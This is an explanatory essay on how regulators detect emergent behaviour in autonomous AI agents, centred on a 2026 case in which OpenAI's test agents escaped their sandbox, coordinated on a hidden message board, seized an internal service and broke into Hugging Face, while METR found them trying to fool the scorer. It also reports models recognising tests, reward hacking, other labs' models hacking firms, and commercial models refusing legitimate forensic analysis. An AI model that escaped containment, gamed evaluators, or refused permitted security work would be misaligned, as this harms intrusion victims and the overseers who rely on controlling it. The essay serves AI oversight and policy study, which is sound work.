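# Governing autonomous AI systems: how regulators detect unexpected behaviour and design international instruments

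## Why regulators often miss what autonomous AI systems do

An autonomous AI system, or agent, takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A coding agent reads a bug report, changes the program, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. A driverless car similarly observes the road, acts and adjusts. Governments oversee such systems through laws, technical standards and supervising agencies, as they do medicines and aircraft, but agents sometimes behave in ways that nobody, including their developers, specified or foresaw. This emergent behaviour can arise from training, use or interaction between systems.

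Gahnberg (2021), in *What rules?*, builds on the definition in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook: an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A designer must therefore specify the performance measure (what counts as good behaviour), the environment, the actuators and the sensors. For a driverless car, these might be a safe and comfortable trip, the road network, the steering and brakes, and the cameras and GPS. Changing any of the four produces a different agent. Gahnberg concludes that a regulator should care less about how intelligent a system is than about what it does on its own in a given setting. This matters more now than in 2021 because an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a reader follows it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*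 (2026), the product of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, identifies direct action as the difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

### Abilities, tendencies and patterns

Some unexpected behaviour is an ability that nobody predicted. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, recount a well-known case from earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues, in which developers had trained language models to predict text, not to add. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

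Training can also produce a tendency, which is something the system does habitually and not just something it can do. Developers often train agents by scoring their attempts and reinforcing the ones that score well, but a high-scoring attempt is not always what the developer wanted. For example, a coding agent scored on whether its code passes tests may learn to write code that passes them but doesn't do what the user needs. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly exploit loopholes in the evaluations that developers set them.

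A third kind of behaviour appears only when systems interact. Berti and colleagues describe in their survey how groups of language-model agents can settle on shared conventions that no developer gave them. A minority of agents can also shift the whole group. An examiner who tested each agent alone would miss this behaviour.

### Why rules written in advance fit badly

Conventional safety rules set limits on known hazards, such as the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed. These rules work because engineers can predict what brakes will do. *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021), an overview of the field for policy scholars, explains why AI systems are hard to regulate this way and presents their unexpected behaviour as a problem of government as much as of engineering.

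Gahnberg starts with the fact that a machine-learning system derives its decision rules from data. Its behaviour therefore depends on the data more than on anything a programmer wrote, and nearly identical inputs can lead to very different outputs. It is hard to specify "correct" behaviour for such a system, and harder still to verify it in advance. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, goes further, saying that developers design a neural network's structure and training algorithm, and that everything the network can do after that is emergent. Developers learn what the network can do by trying it. Google learned after releasing its photo software that it had labelled some Black people as gorillas. Gahnberg relates that the company reportedly removed the category after failing to correct the classifier.

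Autonomous systems can also behave unexpectedly in conditions that nobody tested, which engineers call corner cases. Taeihagh cites fatal crashes of partially autonomous Teslas that misread conditions they had not met in testing. Simulation helps, but designers can only simulate what they imagine. With a general-purpose model, it is users who try many of the untested cases. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and two researchers later discovered that it answered a request to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a definition of the word "distribute". *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, takes this as a sign that developers do not know about some of their models' behaviour until users discover it. Testing before release does not close the gap because, as the same article explains, it is far easier to show that a behaviour is present than that it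 is absent. If a model lies once in a hundred trials, the examiner knows it can lie, but a model that never lies in those trials might still do so later.

If an AI agent passes a hundred trials drawn at random from real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail thirty thousand of them. This calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere, but Bengio and colleagues found it increasingly common for models to distinguish a test from deployment.

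Companies hold most of the evidence that does exist. The provider, which develops or supplies an AI system, knows how it trained the system and what its own tests found. The deployer, which puts the system to use, may know what the system did on a particular day. For a scheduling agent, the provider might be an AI company and the deployer a hospital. The Singapore Consensus also lists cloud platforms and open-source projects among those who share responsibility for agents, so even a cooperative company may hold only part of the evidence. The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 also raises the question of who knew what, and when.

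This information asymmetry affects the rules themselves. Taeihagh describes regulators who lag behind the technology and so write laws too general to be effective. Sometimes lawmakers deliberately leave programmers' duties vague so that programmers can keep improving their code, but this also makes it easier for programmers to escape responsibility for what the code does. Developers also have reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing attacks, and intellectual property law protects that secrecy. Regulators who lack expertise then turn to developers for advice and risk adopting their view of what needs regulating.

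Taeihagh is less convincing on liability. Existing law treats a machine as a tool under its operator's control, and he argues that humans cannot always be expected to answer for the behaviour of a machine that adapts its own rules. But a developer can foresee that errors will happen, even without knowing which ones. It can limit what the agent has access to, monitor what it does and keep a way to stop it, and a court or regulator can check whether it took these steps. Taeihagh was also writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for one domain such as driving or image recognition. His diagnosis applies more strongly to general-purpose agents, which meet a wider range of situations and can do more in each.

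### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators had trouble with timing before modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston argued that society can change a technology cheaply early in its life, but knows too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

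AI systems fit the first half of the dilemma very well, since some of their behaviour is discovered only after release. They may even make the problem worse. A new car model behaves much like the last one, but CFG warns that nobody can safely infer the abilities of the next, larger AI model from those of its predecessor, so part of what a regulator has learned becomes outdated with each version.

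How long an AI system stays easy to control depends on how its provider distributes it. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it quickly, at least until too many businesses depend on it. If the provider instead publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), the period of easy control can end on the day of release, because anyone can copy the weights and the provider cannot alter or withdraw those copies. The Singapore Consensus describes the resulting spread of risk as irreversible.

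Instead of looking for the right moment to regulate, regulators can revise rules repeatedly as information comes in, an approach Taeihagh discusses as adaptive governance. Examples include laws that require regular risk assessments, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a technology or a legal arrangement under a regulator's supervision. This makes early mistakes less harmful, but it requires a steady flow of information to the regulator, and that information is scarce.

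### Whether emergence is an artefact of measurement

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "emergent" in a narrow sense. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Wei catalogued 137 such abilities. This worried people concerned with policy, because a dangerous ability might appear the same way. Some researchers, however, doubt that these jumps in ability are real.

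Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparently sudden gains in ability can result from how a test is scored. Language models produce text in small units called tokens; in arithmetic, a token can be a digit. Suppose the probability *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has *L* tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly $p^L$. For a five-token answer, as *p* rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. For the same models, the average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

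The researchers tested the idea on GPT-3 models, where the jumps in arithmetic performance smoothed out once answers received partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Although their paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion, they expressly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

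The replies have been mixed. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can overstate a model's ability. For example, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit when the correct sum is 9724, but it is off by 7,000. They also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found that jumps persisted on two common benchmarks under smoother scores. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions, though gains became hard to predict past a certain size. Perhaps the most useful result in the survey is from Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained the same small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but the results of single runs could jump. If this holds for large models,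 both sides have been observing the same phenomenon, and a company that trains one very expensive model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

According to CSET, the US House Science Committee made a cruder version of this objection, writing that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the work on emergent abilities. Regulators would be wrong to take reassurance from this. Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measures after the jumps had already appeared, and CSET points out that such measures are hard to construct in advance for a complicated task like planning a biological attack. All-or-nothing scores also often measure the outcome that matters, such as whether an agent succeeds in breaking into a computer. In 2024, CSET gave the hypothetical example of a model that suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws. Two years later, the Singapore Consensus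 reported that new models had abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

Forecasts of new AI abilities may improve. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in 30 small language models of identical design, the formation of one internal component predicted when a later ability would appear, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. The method covers only small models, and only abilities that researchers have already named and whose internal precursors they know. It also requires access to the model's internals during training, which developers have but regulators usually don't.

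The dispute is only about abilities that appear as models grow. Unexpected behaviour can also come from tendencies that models learn in training and from patterns that form when systems interact, and regulators have to deal with it whatever its cause.

### What the regulator has to do

Regulators can use binding rules, which are laws and regulations that an authority can enforce, or non-binding rules, known as soft law, which include voluntary standards, guidelines and codes of conduct. Taeihagh writes that soft law is faster to amend than a statute, but nobody can guarantee that companies will follow it. Much of AI safety still depends on soft law. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. They also found that most such efforts remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some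 practices into law.

Both types of rule depend on information about individual events. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did. If the hospital's scheduling agent wipes the appointment records and patients go untreated, that is an incident, but if the same command fails only because the agent lacks permission, it is a near miss. An outsider could learn as much about the agent from the near miss as from the incident, but is much less likely to hear of it.

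Regulating an autonomous AI system involves five steps, each depending on the one before. Someone has to notice the behaviour, either in testing before release or in monitoring afterwards. Someone then has to report it, which requires deciding in advance which events must be reported and by whom. The regulator has to work out from the reports whether the problem is a fault in one deployment or a tendency of the model that affects every deployer. It then has to restrict or stop the system, often before the behaviour is fully explained. Finally, it has to coordinate with other countries, because a provider can supply the same model to dozens of them on the same day.

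## Who knew what, and when, in the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI had given the agents an exercise that measures hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The case is a test of noticing, the first of the regulator's five steps, because traces of the behaviour existed for two months before anyone in charge understood them.

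Most of the dates come from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the victim's first account, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, contains a day-by-day chronology. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) worked out several more dates from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert in June, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, adds events in May that an outside researcher uncovered in September.

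| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | Whom they told | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages inside OpenAI's systems; took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody | The messages on 5 August, the theft of one user's credential on 26 August, the rest in mid-September |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI | Not the leaders who handled the July response | The internet access on 5 August, the team's sighting on 26 August |
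| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | A monitoring tool | On-call staff, who let the test continue | The alert on 26 August |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI's security team | The supplier of the service's software | 5 August |
| 8 July | Got out again and set up a new message board | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody | 5 August |
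| 9–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, between 13 and 15 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July | The intrusion on 16 July, with its source unknown |
| 13–19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, through an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face, on 20 July | OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Before August | Models from Anthropic, a rival company, entered the systems of three outside organisations | Anthropic, on reviewing its records | Not known | Early August at the latest |
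| 29 July–16 August | Nothing new: an outside review of the July attack | METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations | OpenAI, in private reports | 26 August |
| "Recent months", as of September | Tens of thousands of events of mixed kinds at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies and security researchers | Unnamed sources told Axios | 26 September |

### How long each step took

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within four days. OpenAI had far better evidence but noticed it eight days after the same starting point, and nearly ten weeks after the first trace in its own systems.

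| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' first message, 12 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| First sighting by OpenAI staff, late May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 7 to 8 weeks |
| The monitoring tool's alert, 27 June | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 22 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face's detection | 2 to 4 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | 5 days |
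| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's public admission, 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI's public admission, 21 July | Alabama's subpoena, 24 or 25 August | About 5 weeks |

These figures depend on the start date used. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack from 9 July, when the agents had begun searching outside services for help with their exercise. In OpenAI's chronology, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

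The 68-day figure is a little unfair to OpenAI. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and hardly anyone would have read that as the start of a cyberattack. OpenAI's handling of the later warnings is harder to excuse. In late May a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, but the leaders who ran the July response did not know about the board or what it meant. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios reports that on-call staff traced it to agents using the board and decided that the test did not need to stop.

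In early July OpenAI's security team removed the agents' access and rebuilt the failed service, which incidentally erased the message board. The company then restarted the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agents broke out again, undetected, two days after the clean-up, whereas OpenAI's chronology puts the finished repair and the new escape on the same day, 8 July. Whichever timing is right, staff had repaired the service without asking why the agents had attacked it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

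Hugging Face had fewer clues but interpreted them better. It was using language models to separate real alarms from daily noise, and it detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its investigators wanted an AI model to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 actions, but the commercial models they tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, though such work usually takes days.

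Officials were slower than either company. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, but in late July Forlini could not establish whether or when the FBI had heard. The earliest dated formal step on the public record appears to be a subpoena that the Alabama attorney general's office sent to OpenAI in the week of 24 August, a month after OpenAI's role became public. Other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry by 10 September, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), and he chaired a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order to keep its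 agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

A state prosecutor and a Senate subcommittee can demand documents and testimony, but neither supervises AI companies from day to day. OpenAI's chronology mentions no notice to a government agency between May and 21 July, though this leaves open whether any law required one.

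### Companies, victims, outsiders and officials

OpenAI disclosed, in stages, most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour inside its own systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified two of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, released publicly that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it described the unnamed model as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release, and added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. According to the August report, the agents had also run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

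OpenAI also gave a flattering first account of who had caught the agents, stating that its security team had found the activity internally. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Willison's reconstruction largely reconciles the two accounts. OpenAI's staff found agents loose in their own network on 19 July. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so because of the attack, and only then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

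Victims of an intrusion may see its effects without knowing its cause. Hugging Face could list the datasets and credentials the intruder had reached, and found no sign of tampering with its public models. It could also tell that an autonomous agent was at work, but it did not know whose model the agent used, or whether that model was a commercial service or freely downloadable. The Record notes that five days passed before OpenAI answered that question. Victims' accounts can also need correcting. After early reports that agents had accessed the systems of Modal, a cloud platform, Hugging Face clarified that the agents had entered an application belonging to one of Modal's customers and had not compromised Modal itself.

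Outsiders found things that OpenAI had missed. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed the event. According to Claims Journal, the report described the theft of one user's credential, but researchers said the probing went beyond that. Wiedermann-Moeller's view that catching the probing would have prevented the July attack is plausible but unproven, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that it led to a breach or was part of that attack. No one described the probing in public until just over four months after it happened.

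Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that another outsider, an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective, found an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, before the company's staff knew about it. But outside researchers depend on traces that agents leave in public places, so they could not have seen the message board inside OpenAI, which was the best early evidence.

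Government bodies contributed less, with one exception. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of advanced models for the British government, which allowed it to document 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August. The Australian government was in a weaker position when an OpenAI agent got into its public portal for health statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in late September, after a telephone call with Altman, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records his complaint that OpenAI took too long to reveal it. The government said the agent had reached no personal information.

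### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research to examine the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work by three researchers at OpenAI's offices. They used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

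The investigators also published their terms of work, which limit what a regulator can learn from the report. OpenAI set the dates in scope. Fortune (2026) gave them as 7 to 13 July. METR's footnote gives 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's handling of the incident. As a result, no one independent examined why OpenAI missed its own warnings, which is the most useful question for a regulator.

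OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. In a footnote, the investigators said they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents would not have to weigh how it worded its findings against companies' willingness to give it access.

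The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site at OpenAI. When they questioned how the company had assembled the data, and later pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. There was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

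OpenAI described the attack mainly as an attempt to find answers to the exercise, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August account also describes agents reasoning about the scorer, so the two reports differ in emphasis. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped an agent that was trying to learn the scoring method.

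### Incidents at other companies

After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records and announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Meta then reported that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. ABC News reports that the same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in these cases, and that Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A regulator who counted these incidents as independent failures would miss that they shared a contractor.

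Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Their view has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both deliberately relaxed their models' safeguards for these tests, and the models hacked real systems while trying to complete their assigned tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes later reports in which both companies likewise blamed small operational mistakes, along with tasks that were too hard or impossible. But better-built environments had not solved the problem by September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped again on 20 September, a month after the company had announced stronger controls. This time OpenAI published an account within five days and paused training.

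### What the Axios count includes

On 26 September the news site Axios published a much larger figure. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The report covers only those two companies and counts steps by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The count includes failed attempts, as well as events in the real world and in internal tests, including some tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

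Many of them are therefore not incidents, meaning events that contributed to harm, and some are not even near misses. When staff have made a task impossible to complete inside a sealed test environment, a model's attempt to leave is a test result. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave in 1.5% of such runs. At that rate, a company would log 10,000 attempts in about 670,000 runs, and Mills' sources say the companies have done hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The total could reflect the amount of testing as much as the models' behaviour, and a company that tested less would look safer.

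Other counts are far smaller because their criteria are stricter. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged "dozens" of further cases since July in which its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an earlier catalogue, contains 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and two more that companies shared anonymously. METR had also found over 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, but included only those it thought most interesting. These numbers cannot be used as rates because nobody has published how many runs or hours of use they came from.

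METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The raw total provides few such facts, but it does help explain what happened at OpenAI that summer. If odd behaviour was turning up on anything like this scale, the staff who looked at the 27 June alert had to pick it out from a great many others, most of which would turn out not to matter. A regulator who asked for every such event would have the same difficulty and would know less about the systems involved.

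## Testing and monitoring a single system

Evidence about an AI system's behaviour can come from tests before release, the provider's monitoring of the system in use, deployers' logs, complaints from users and victims, and outside researchers or whistleblowers. In the Hugging Face case, the best early evidence was inside OpenAI, where no regulator was looking. The law determines how much of this evidence a regulator can get. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, is often called the first comprehensive AI law. Its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in schools or courts. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers use to build chatbots and agents.

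### Tests before release

Before releasing a system, a provider usually measures what it can do on sample tasks and has people try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Such tests are good at finding common behaviour. If an agent tries to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs, as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did when its task was impossible, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 200 runs.

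Rare behaviour is much harder to find. The earlier figure of 3% for a hundred clean trials comes from a general rule. Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, at the 95% confidence level, is the *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

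$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when *p* is small, *p* is about $3/n$. So 3,000 clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that does a million runs a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

| Clean test runs | Failure rate the test cannot exclude | Failures a day, at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
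| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A provider would have to repeat these runs for every new version of the model. Three days of real use would produce as many runs as the largest test in the table, which is the main reason to keep monitoring a system after release.

Real use also differs from testing, so a system that does well with one group of users may do badly with another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the AI Act handles agents, describes an Anthropic trial in which its Claude model ran an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of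 *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Testers need to repeat tasks as well as vary them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that an agent may produce different results when given the same task twice, so running each test task once is not enough. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

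The provider holds the test results and largely decides which tests to run. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the AI Office, a supervisory body within the European Commission, when it expects a model in training to become powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and, around the time of release, a report on the model's evaluations and safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The code lets signatories choose the evaluation methods they consider "appropriate".

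Most high-risk AI systems in the EU can be sold without prior approval from an authority. The provider checks its own compliance and registers a declaration in an EU database. Authorities can demand documents and datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. But a regulator that only reads a provider's results cannot tell what a different test would have found. The UK's AI Security Institute avoids this problem by running its own tests.

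### The provider's monitoring chain

Once a system is in use, the provider can observe far more runs than it could test, but its staff cannot read them all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers monitor runs in layers. Real-time classifiers, which are fast automated filters, screen the system's inputs and outputs. Slower classifiers then analyse the flagged cases more thoroughly. Other monitors periodically search stored logs in bulk for failures that the fast filters cannot recognise. Finally, people triage the alerts by discarding the false ones, judging how serious the others are and passing them to someone who can act.

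The layers are necessary because serious failures are rare. If ten of a million daily runs go badly wrong, a fast classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless runs produces about 1,009 alerts, more than 99% of them false. If a slower classifier then dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps eight of the nine real ones, people receive about 18 cases to review. That is a manageable number, but the classifiers have missed two real failures, which the provider will find only through log analysis or a complaint.

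Setting an alert threshold requires judgement. One Microsoft monitor reports an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Lowering the percentage or shortening the period would catch more problems but raise more false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that providers write down how many false and missed alerts they will tolerate, and recalibrate after every major change to the system. They would also forbid software that filters out repeated alerts from hiding severe or unfamiliar ones. These measures don't help if staff misjudge a valid alert at triage, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June 2026.

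The best figures on how often automated monitors miss problems come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compared hundreds of thousands of incidents involving services such as Azure OpenAI, which sells access to GPT models, with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

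| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to contain an incident (in units that hide the real figures) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The people in the first row were customers and engineers. The gap was partly due to the services being new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service. The gap may have narrowed since.

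Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring. That is fair for these services, but the figure is weak evidence about agents because most of the incidents had little to do with how a model behaved. Chen and colleagues sorted a smaller set of severe incidents by hand and found that 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments and only 14.5% were invalid output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter. Users often spotted the invalid output themselves, which suggests that monitors are worst at detecting the kind of failure that matters most here. But the records come from one company, end in early 2024, before agents were in wide use, and omit incidents that nobody noticed.

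A regulator could still use the measure. If a provider's customers keep reporting serious failures that its monitors missed, the monitors need improvement, regardless of how the provider's documents describe them. Those documents are often vague. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their systems' output, while the other five made only general or unclear commitments. The companies may do more monitoring than their frameworks describe.

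There is no accepted standard for monitoring AI systems. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. One complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

### What an agent's log must keep

An agent's log has to contain much more than a record of its conversations. Such a record shows fairly completely what a chatbot did, but an investigator also needs to know what an agent did to other systems and why it was able to. The table applies Sidhu and colleagues' recommendations to the earlier example of a hospital's scheduling agent that wipes the appointment records.

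| What the log keeps | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every instruction, document and web page the agent received | Whether someone asked for the deletion, or text in a file misled the agent |
| Every action and its result, with the time | Which command wiped the records, and what the agent had tried before |
| The model's version and settings | Whether the agent's behaviour changed after an update |
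| The agent's permissions, and any changes to them | Why the agent was able to delete records at all |
| Changes to safeguards, and approvals by staff | Whether someone had switched off a protection, and who agreed to it |
| The number of people affected, and for how long | How serious the incident was |

The technical details matter because the same symptom can have very different causes. Chen and colleagues mention faulty processors that made a model produce gibberish. Anyone who saw only the output might have blamed the model, but the remedy was to replace the hardware.

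No single organisation is likely to hold all the information in the table. The hospital would know the agent's permissions and who approved them, while the provider would know about changes to the model. A third company might run a tool that the agent used, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such toolmakers largely fall outside the AI Act's categories. Deployers also have rather limited duties under the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them. They may leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the deployer to carry these out. The deployer must assign competent staff, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend it if a risk appears. Poor instructions from the provider would therefore probably lead to poor monitoring by the hospital.

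To combine records from several organisations, an investigator needs a way to tell which records concern the same agent. One way is an agent identifier, a label that stays with one running copy of an agent as it moves between services. Hugging Face waited five days to learn whose agent had broken in, and might have learned this at once if the agent had carried an identifier. Rao and colleagues report that the use of identifiers is not yet standardised. Watermarking the agent's output is not a substitute, because a hostile user can easily remove a watermark from text.

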